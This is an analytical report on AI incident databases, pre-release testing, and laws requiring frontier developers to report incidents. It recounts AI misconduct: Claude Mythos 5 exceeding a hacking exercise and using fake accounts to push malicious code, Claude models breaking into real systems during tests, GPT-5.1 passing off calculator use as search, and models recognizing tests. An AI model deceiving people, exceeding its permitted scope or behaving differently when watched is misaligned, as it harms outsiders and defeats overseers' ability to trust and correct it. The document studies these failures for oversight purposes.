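The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software to find incidents in news coverage. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident has led to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. If a reporter discovered that a lender's model could offer absurd interest rates,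 but no customer had yet received one, that would be a hazard.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds cases | Volunteers and editors | Anyone may submit | Software that scans the news |
| Who decides | Human editors | Human reviewers | Language models |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies | Harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) |
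| Size | 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 | 1,060 complete entries by December 2024 | About 19,660 incidents and hazards on December 5, 2026 |

Counts of reported AI incidents are rising quickly. AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's monitor grew by about 725 entries between November 10 and December 5, 2026, or 29 a day. But TIME attributes part of the rise in AIID's numbers to growing media attention, and the OECD notes on the monitor's home page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though it had called the share stable in a conference talk in January 2026 (OECD, 2026). This share doesn't measure how often AI systems fail, because AI news also includes stories about product launches and share prices.

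### One incident from event to entry

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a failure must pass to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes in detail a case that shows how easily a failure can be filtered out. In the summer of 2023, someone reportedly used AI to make fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, and the images circulated among students. The case became AIID's Incident 597.

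Someone first had to notice the harm. The images circulated in private group chats, and the school didn't learn of them until October. If the students who saw them had kept quiet, the girls might never have known. Someone also had to recognize that the images were made with AI, since a victim who mistook a fake for a stolen photograph would have reported a different offense.

The case came closest to being lost at the recording stage, because nobody recovered the images, which hampered the police investigation. The surviving record consisted of accounts from students and staff who had seen the images, a letter in which one parent urged others to demand a better response, and a group of parents' written account of their dealings with the school.

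Those accounts then had to reach someone who would publish them. A 14-year-old student, who said she was one of more than 30 victims, spoke out with her mother and started a charity. Many people in her position would probably prefer to stay anonymous. The local council also acknowledged the incident, and British news outlets reported it, which gave AIID's volunteers more chances to notice it. Finally, the case had to fall within the database's scope, which it did because the images had circulated. If a student had generated an image and shown nobody, that would probably not have counted as an incident under AIID's rules. The database counts the whole episode as one incident, regardless of how many girls it harmed.

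As with complaints, the losses at each step compound. If each of the six filters let through half the cases, only one failure in 64 would reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues think a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the United States has a high chance of inclusion. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter and no journalist covers it, so the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

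### Who was harmed and who responded

Richards and colleagues analyzed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and their 4,743 reports, downloaded in March 2025. Two of them sorted the victims into groups by hand and checked each other's work. AI harmed members of the public going about ordinary civic life in 39 percent of incidents, users of the system in 35 percent, and people made vulnerable by factors such as age or poverty in 34 percent. One incident can fall into several groups. Recurring types of incident include Tesla crashes (41 incidents) and scams (44), most of which used deepfakes. In 9.4 percent of incidents, nobody had identified either the system's developer or whoever used it, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

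In 2023 AIID's editors began to tag official responses, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 tagged reports were proactive statements from a responsible company, and none of the five had enough technical detail for other developers to learn from. Most of the others quoted companies answering a journalist or described what parents, lawmakers and other outsiders did. In the Westfield case, for example, New Jersey committed to drafting a law against making and sharing such images.

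Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, found many more company statements in AIAAIC's records. They developed a list of possible responses from 200 incidents, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to look for them in all 1,060 complete entries. Measured against human coding of a sample of 200, the model was right about what happened 87 percent of the time and about who did it 79 percent of the time.

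| Response | Share of the 1,060 incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 17% |
| Penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 11% |
| Public outcry | 9% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 4% |

The two studies are compatible because Xiao and colleagues counted denials and excuses as statements, whereas Richards and colleagues looked for companies that had acknowledged an incident without being asked. Both found that companies seldom did much to put things right.

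Xiao and colleagues also come closest to measuring how often affected people raised the alarm. Affected users joined a public outcry in 28 incidents and sued in 84. Affected people who weren't users joined an outcry in about six and sued in 27. Together, these make up at most 14 percent of the total, since some incidents may be counted more than once.

That figure doesn't measure the share of failures that victims discovered first. If a victim tipped off a reporter, the data may show only a media investigation, and someone who sued may have learned of the harm from the news. The counts are also small enough that the model's mistakes about who acted could change them considerably. Lawsuits are probably more common among recorded incidents than among all failures, because a lawsuit is itself a news story.

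Counts by Xiao and colleagues suggest that affected people started more lawsuits than regulators and advocacy groups did, although their paper states the opposite. Affected people sued in up to 111 incidents, compared with at most 67 for regulators and advocacy groups combined. Low public outcry still fits the paper's broader point that affected people have little influence over what happens after a harm.

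### What a count of incidents can't show

By May 2024 AIID listed Tesla as the company operating the system in 39 incidents and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in 12. There were far more Teslas on the road, so the higher count doesn't mean Tesla's software was more dangerous. The databases don't record how much each system is used, such as the number of miles driven or loans decided, so Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as safety rates. Even comparing one product's incidents over several years is risky, because a company can change a system completely and keep the system's name.

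The records also reflect what the press chooses to cover. Of the 905 incidents AIAAIC had recorded by May 2024, 47 percent involved the United States alone. Media and entertainment accounted for 21 percent, and banking and financial services for 4 percent. The press seldom reports slightly unfair credit scores, so the low figure for banking is weak evidence that AI rarely harms bank customers. The databases' editorial rules add to this imbalance. AIID classifies a report of a statistical disparity as an "issue" rather than an incident until someone can identify particular events behind it. An auditor's finding that a lender's scores were a few points too low for one group might therefore not be counted as an incident.

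The counts also combine malfunctions with deliberate misuse. The AI Incident Database's roundup for early 2026 describes a steady stream of deepfake scams and a cluster of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence (AI Incident Database, 2026). A voice-cloning tool used in a scam may have worked as its developer intended, while an agent that deletes the wrong files has malfunctioned. A rising total could mean that AI systems have become less reliable or that more criminals have learned to use them.

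Most entries, like the one about facial recognition in New Orleans, also contain too little detail to find a cause. A report of a false match may not show whether the photo was too blurry or the police accepted too weak a match. Richards and colleagues mention one exception, a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death in an autonomous vehicle crash. The study could use official investigation reports, which don't exist for most incidents.

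### Whether an undercount is a useful minimum

Mengesha and colleagues defend using incident database counts as a minimum for the number of failures, even if the databases miss most of them. One of their own case studies shows how little such a minimum can reveal. In it, they asked how often US users who turned to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm got a reply that encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

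Mengesha and colleagues couldn't count such replies directly, so they estimated the number from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded badly to such conversations. The researchers applied both rates to their estimates of how many Americans used any chatbot, then compared the results with AIID's records.

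| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

The estimates suggest that the total number of bad replies rose by two-thirds while the share of conversations with one fell by almost half. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude instead that chatbots had become much more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues are only moderately confident that use grew while the harm per conversation fell. Allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, they put the chance at 59 percent. The absolute numbers are even less certain, because OpenAI had measured bad replies on deliberately challenging conversations and other companies'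 chatbots may behave differently. But even if the 2025 estimate were ten times too high, there would still have been 400,000 bad replies, compared with six individual cases in AIID.

The recorded minimum may not be a true minimum, either. Almost all the increase in recorded harms came from two entries that described general problems rather than single events. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which doesn't establish that the chatbot answered them badly. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may record a lawsuit filed months later as a new incident. AIID's human editors merge such reports, but the database records allegations without establishing whether they are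 true.

Researchers sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one database has 100 incidents of some type, another has 80, and 40 appear in both. The first database has half of the second's incidents, so if the two found their cases independently, the first would have about half of all such incidents, for a total of around 200. But AIID and the OECD's monitor rely on much of the same news coverage, so an incident in one is more likely to be in the other. The true total would then be higher than 200, and neither list would contain incidents that no journalist had covered.

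A minimum count is more useful when most cases become public. Fatal crashes of driverless cars, for instance, attract reporters and regulators, so a carefully checked count should be close to the true number. One well-documented incident can also show testers that a failure they hadn't thought of is possible. For private harms such as conversations about suicide, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

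### Recorded incidents and tests before release

AIID's rules exclude much of what testers find. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that didn't qualify because a risk counts as an incident only if it has led to an actual event. Under the current rules, a legal citation that a chatbot invented becomes an incident if a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if the lawyer catches it in a draft. If a developer finds and fixes a fault in testing, there is no incident to record, so the databases can't show how many failures testing has prevented.

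The next table compares what the databases tend to record with what pre-release tests can find. It is based on the databases' rules and how such tests work, not on a count of cases.

| Failure | Incident databases | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| A model can help with a deadly attack, but nobody has used it for one | At most an issue or hazard | Can find it |
| A security flaw that the developer fixes before anyone exploits it | Usually absent | Can find it |
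| A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself | Present if the case becomes public | Can find it with realistic conversations |
| A lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented | Present | Can measure how often the model invents citations, but not whether lawyers check them |
| Police arrest the wrong man after a false facial recognition match | Present if the case becomes public | Can measure false matches, but not how much officers rely on them |
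| A scammer uses a voice-cloning tool that works as intended | Present | Can check whether the tool has safeguards against impersonation, but not whom scammers will target |
| A credit score is slightly too low for one group | Rarely present | Can find it by comparing groups |

Dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet, and flaws that developers fix before they cause harm, mostly show up only in tests. Incident records add information about how people used a system, for example that a lawyer didn't check its citations or a police officer trusted a facial recognition match. These are often failures of an organization as much as of a model, so testing the model alone would give at best a partial warning.

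Richards, Xiao, Mengesha and their colleagues didn't compare incidents with the results of developers' own tests. A researcher could take incidents that involve a known model and check whether its developer had tested for the same failure before release. This would distinguish failures that nobody had looked for from those that the tests missed and those that the developer knew about but accepted. The main obstacle is the quality of the records. Many news reports omit the model's version, and when nobody knows who built the system, as with many deepfakes, the researcher has no test results to check.

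## Whether tests before release predict how frontier models behave afterwards

News reports about AI failures rarely mention whether the developer had tested for them, but OpenAI and Anthropic published this information about two failures in 2025. OpenAI explained how its tests missed the problem with a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, and Anthropic explained how its tests missed three bugs that made Claude's answers worse. Both companies had reason to present their mistakes favorably, but their accounts are more believable because they include embarrassing admissions.

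### The flattering ChatGPT update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Dai and colleagues describe users complaining online that it had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Some of these users had written deliberately provocative prompts, so the complaints came partly from informal testing.

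OpenAI had tested the update in several ways.

| Test before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard questions on math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that something was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
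| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had started to reward the model in training for earning a thumbs-up from users, and it used the same kind of rating to judge the model in the trial. A model that learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both. Someone who wants to stop taking a medication may like a chatbot that agrees, so a good rating can't show that an answer was harmless. OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

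OpenAI considered delaying the update because staff testers had doubts about it, but went ahead because trial users rated it well. Although better tests would have helped, the failure was partly one of judgment, since OpenAI chose to discount the testers' warning.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted only about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that seriously harmed one user in 10,000 could have hurt 50,000 people. OpenAI says it relied on user feedback and internal signals, so we can't tell how much longer the correction would have taken without complaints.

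OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't paid enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts which found that descriptions of using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Such posts can't show how common this use was, but anyone following them could have noticed the growth almost as it happened. That growth would have given OpenAI a reason to test for sycophancy months before the update.

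After the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models and comment on them before release, which would make a form of complaint part of testing.

### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025. The bugs arose in the systems that run the models, so even a perfect test of each model before its release would have missed them.

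| Fault | Began | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for longer texts | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed September 4, and complete on Anthropic's own platforms by September 16 |
| Stray foreign characters and obvious coding errors appeared in answers | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| The system sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Late August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

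Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The first bug initially misdirected only 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose users normally dislike 5 percent of answers and disliked 10 percent of the answers to misdirected requests. The share of all answers they disliked would have risen from 5 to 5.04 percent, which is easy to mistake for chance.

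On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. With the same invented rates of dislike, the overall rate would then have been 5.8 percent. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. Their reports seemed to contradict each other, and Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase in complaints with the August 29 change.

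Before deploying such changes widely, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and performance checks, had engineers try the system, and released the changes to small groups of users. None of this revealed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a poor step didn't necessarily spoil a benchmark answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

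The word-selection bug was especially hard to test for because its effects depended on what other operations the computer was running, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A system can therefore behave differently while being examined for purely mechanical reasons.

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, and took another week or so to deploy the first fixes. User reports then helped it find that the word-selection bug might also affect Opus 3. It declared the incident resolved on September 17 (*Model output quality*, 2025). Anthropic's problem was harder than OpenAI's because it had to separate three faults that affected different models on different machines, whereas OpenAI had sent one update to everybody and its effects were obvious in a single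 screenshot.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. Such tests might have caught the misdirected requests, which nobody could have found by examining the model alone. The company also asked users to keep reporting problems, and said their descriptions of specific changes had helped it isolate the bugs.

These two episodes are good evidence that users can find faults that several kinds of tests have missed. They don't show how often this happens, because developers rarely publish accounts of faults that users never noticed.

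### Misbehavior that testers found first

Testers have also found serious misbehavior that no user had reported. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

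A complaints procedure would have been a poor way to discover this. The developer could see other accounts pressing for approval but might not have known that an AI model controlled them. A user who had given Mythos 5 a similar task might have seen only that it was making progress. AISI, however, could compare everything the model did with the limits of the exercise.

Nine runs in 43 is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 11 to 35 percent. The runs were a hacking exercise in which the model had internet access and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter such behavior.

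Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the company that built the tests had accidentally connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 after searching about 141,000 transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search missed the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The evidence of misbehavior from that test went unrecognized until August, when Anthropic found it while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

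Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but four is a small sample for judging the search's sensitivity, and a model from the same family did the reviewing.

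Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model. So the tests had identified the kind of misbehavior to expect, but people outside the company were still harmed because the testers hadn't reliably confined the models they were studying.

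### High scores and unreliable answers

A benchmark score usually shows how often a model answers correctly on one attempt, or whether it succeeds at least once in several. Neither shows how often the model will fail at something it normally does well. To measure this, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions for *Humanity's First Exam* that most people find easy, in groups of four similar ones. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

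The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100 percent when one success in several attempts was enough, but they averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and similar questions. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two scores ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Small error rates matter most when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 54 percent chance of getting all 20 steps of a task right. It may recover from some errors, as Claude often did, but even when it does, the user could receive a worse answer while the benchmark score stays the same.

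Kelly and colleagues chose questions that were hard for the models. At least one of five models had to get each original question wrong at least once in four attempts, so the results understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The exam consists of single questions, so it can't show how a model behaves over a long conversation or while using other software.

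The team used complaints to decide what to test, starting with mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit after new models were released. The exam could then measure how often models failed, which social media posts can't show because they don't record the total number of attempts. But the exam had the same bias as the posts towards absurd mistakes, because the team kept only questions where a failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. A dull but harmful mistake, such as a slightly wrong dose, would be less likely to qualify.

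### Models that recognize tests

More realistic questions don't help if a model behaves better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the AISI incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognized the tests.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because test results can improve when a model only gets better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves in 1 percent of all other cases. If it recognizes half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.5 percent. If its successor recognizes 90 percent of them, they will measure 0.1 percent. The new model will look five times safer, although both misbehave equally often in real use. Running more tests won't correct this, because the 3/n bound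 on the failure rate applies only to situations that the model treats the same way as the tests.

If testers look only at the runs in which a model showed no sign of recognizing the test, they could exclude the situations that matter most. A scenario that offers a tempting opportunity to cheat, for example, may also look more artificial, which would make the model more likely to recognize it as a test. A model might also recognize a test without mentioning it.

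Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems, it had been told in its instructions that everything was simulated. It might have been more careful if it had known that real organizations would be affected. Good or bad behavior in a declared simulation therefore can't establish how a model would behave outside one.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seems to be growing. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Its main disagreement was that the company's tests might not be sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognized them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of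 its argument that it may underestimate evaluation awareness.

Training can cause a related problem even when a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on safety benchmarks. Similarly, a student who gets a better grade after practicing on old exam papers may have learned the subject or only how to answer familiar questions, and a new kind of question would help show which.

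### Forecasts from small tests and replays of real conversations

Researchers have tried to predict behavior after release in two ways. In one, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set of test queries to a much larger one. If the harmful answer is a specific text, they can calculate the probability that each query elicits it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the model to produce it.

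If the highest of these probabilities is pₘ among m queries, the forecast for n queries has the form

pₙ = pₘ^((m/n)^α)

where the tests determine α. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries elicits the answer once in a million attempts and the worst of 10,000 does so once in 1,000. Multiplying the number of queries by 100 has halved the exponent, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million queries will have a probability of 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3 percent. Nobody testing the first 100 queries in the ordinary way would have seen a single harmful answer.

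If forecasts are usually right to within a factor of ten, a developer can use them to judge whether a problem will probably appear in the first month or almost never, but not whether one model is slightly safer than another. Testers also have to name the harmful answer in advance. The method would not have helped with GPT-4o, whose flattery was common enough that OpenAI would have found it with an ordinary test if it had included one.

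OpenAI's production evaluations address a different weakness, artificial test prompts. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then look for misbehavior. Because the prompts come from real users, they resemble real use and give the new model few clues that it is being tested. The method revealed that GPT-5.1 habitually did simple sums with its web-browsing tool while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking".

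Like any random sample, replayed conversations will probably miss very rare behavior. The grader's false alarms can also outnumber the real cases. If a model misbehaves in one reply in 10,000, replaying 100,000 conversations will produce about ten real cases. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 would add about 100 false alarms, so people would have to check the flagged replies.

Replaying a conversation also keeps the user's messages as they were written to the old model. A flattering new model might lead someone to reveal more or to ask for help with a worse plan, but the old conversation doesn't contain those messages. The problem is worse for agents, since a new model may take an action whose result was never recorded. And old conversations can't include the uses that people will invent for a new ability.

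Some work from 2026 instead observes agents during real tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In a June progress report, METR (2026) rated incidents on two scales: how deceptive the agent was, and how far it knowingly exceeded the user's intended limits, for instance by breaking out of a restricted environment. METR considers such periodic, company-wide assessments more promising than assessing a single model at release. These assessments don't depend on a test resembling real work, but they can only find misbehavior that has already begun, and only if the company keeps adequate records.

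### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Experts can disagree about how far to trust a model even with all of this evidence. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend) was low. It had rated the risk very low in its previous report. The August report covered the company's models as of July 15, including one that had no outside users to complain about it because it was used only inside the company.

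Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was unlikely given its test results, and that its precautions were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. If one of these claims were wrong, the others would still give some assurance of safety. But they all depend on tests and monitoring, and a model that could deceive one test might deceive several.

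METR's reviewers agreed with the overall conclusion but gave less credit to Anthropic's precautions. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found the safeguards and training less persuasive. Confidence based on limited capability will weaken as models become more capable, even if every test result stays the same.

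They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious limitation even when the conclusion is right. If a safe model would pass an assessment 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one 80 percent, a pass reduces the odds that a model is dangerous by only about a sixth, far less than the ninefold reduction in Kaur's example.

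The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples the company had left out of the public version. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report alone would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not examine the company's systems or raw test results. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. The published criticisms are harsh enough to make that believable, but readers can't know whether other companies have blocked similar reviews.

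For a November review of another part of the report, on AI systems that speed up AI research, Anthropic gave METR much more access, sharing extensive non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The two reviews addressed different questions, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgment. A better comparison would have one group of reviewers assess the public report and another assess the same claims with full access.

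## Overseeing frontier models when victims cannot contest in time

Contestation works only when someone who has been harmed knows it and can still get a useful remedy. Some of the worst failures of frontier models may leave no one in that position, so someone else has to notice the failure first. METR's reviewers could criticize Anthropic's monitoring because they had read an internal report that no user could have seen.

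### Who would notice first

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. After his death, his parents found months of conversations about suicide on his phone, and in August 2025 they sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the complaint is right, OpenAI's software detected the danger long before anyone who could have helped him knew about it.

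A user in that position is unlikely to complain, because he may value the conversations that are hurting him. Ordinary tests can miss the problem too. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. Even without that weakening, a model that gives a dangerous reply once in 1,000 times has a 95 percent chance of giving at least one over the course of 3,000 replies, the number a user would receive at 30 a day for 100 days.

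Victims of an attack may notice it without knowing that the attacker used a model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude against about 30 organizations. The hackers, who Anthropic believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, broke into a few of them. Anthropic found the hackers by monitoring its own accounts and then notified the affected organizations. A company that discovered the break-in itself could have repaired its systems but would have had no reason to complain to Anthropic. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no activity to monitor.

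A model can also misbehave inside the company developing it before release, for example by disabling a monitor or falsifying experimental results. No outsider is affected, so only employees, or evaluators whom the company has let in, can notice. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. The employees' opinions don't show that the models are dangerous, but no complaints procedure would have revealed these concerns.

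Unless an attacker uses a downloaded model, the earliest evidence is usually in the developer's records. Most substitutes for an affected party are therefore ways to get that evidence from the developer.

### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers manage their own risks but requires them to disclose how. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, and reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois. The EU regulates the same companies through the AI Act.

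| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code of practice sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
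| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

How an incident is defined matters more than the deadline for reporting it. SB 53 covers catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths or injuries caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over one, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A death like Raine's would normally fall outside this list, as would most cyberattacks. When Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, it deceived a stranger rather than Anthropic, so Anthropic could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report.

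The EU definition includes a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, if the AI directly or indirectly led to it. The law therefore covers chatbot cases, but the developer has to learn of the death and accept that its model contributed. Another California law, on companion chatbots, requires annual reports from July 2027 on how often operators referred users to crisis services, which is a count of the times the safeguard worked.

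For misbehavior inside the company, the most useful part of SB 53 may be a reporting duty that applies even without an incident. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. But the office depends on the developer's own analysis, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's report shows how much a summary can leave out.

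California has published no results yet. The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymized summary until January 2027. A low count of reports will be as hard to interpret as New York City's two complaints about hiring software. The office could make the count more informative by checking how many incidents that became public in other ways had also been reported to it. It must also accept reports from members of the public, though few of them will see the events the law covers.

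SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended a system for reporting adverse events partly because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. The report points out that existing regulators could often act on what such a system reveals. For example, a consumer protection agency can investigate a chatbot that gives customers false information without a new AI law, but only if it learns of the problem.

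### Employees and outside researchers

An employee can report what the company has decided to leave out, if the penalty for speaking up isn't too severe. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another role who finds a falsified test has to rely on California's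 general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report suspected lawbreaking, but much dangerous conduct in AI development is legal. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

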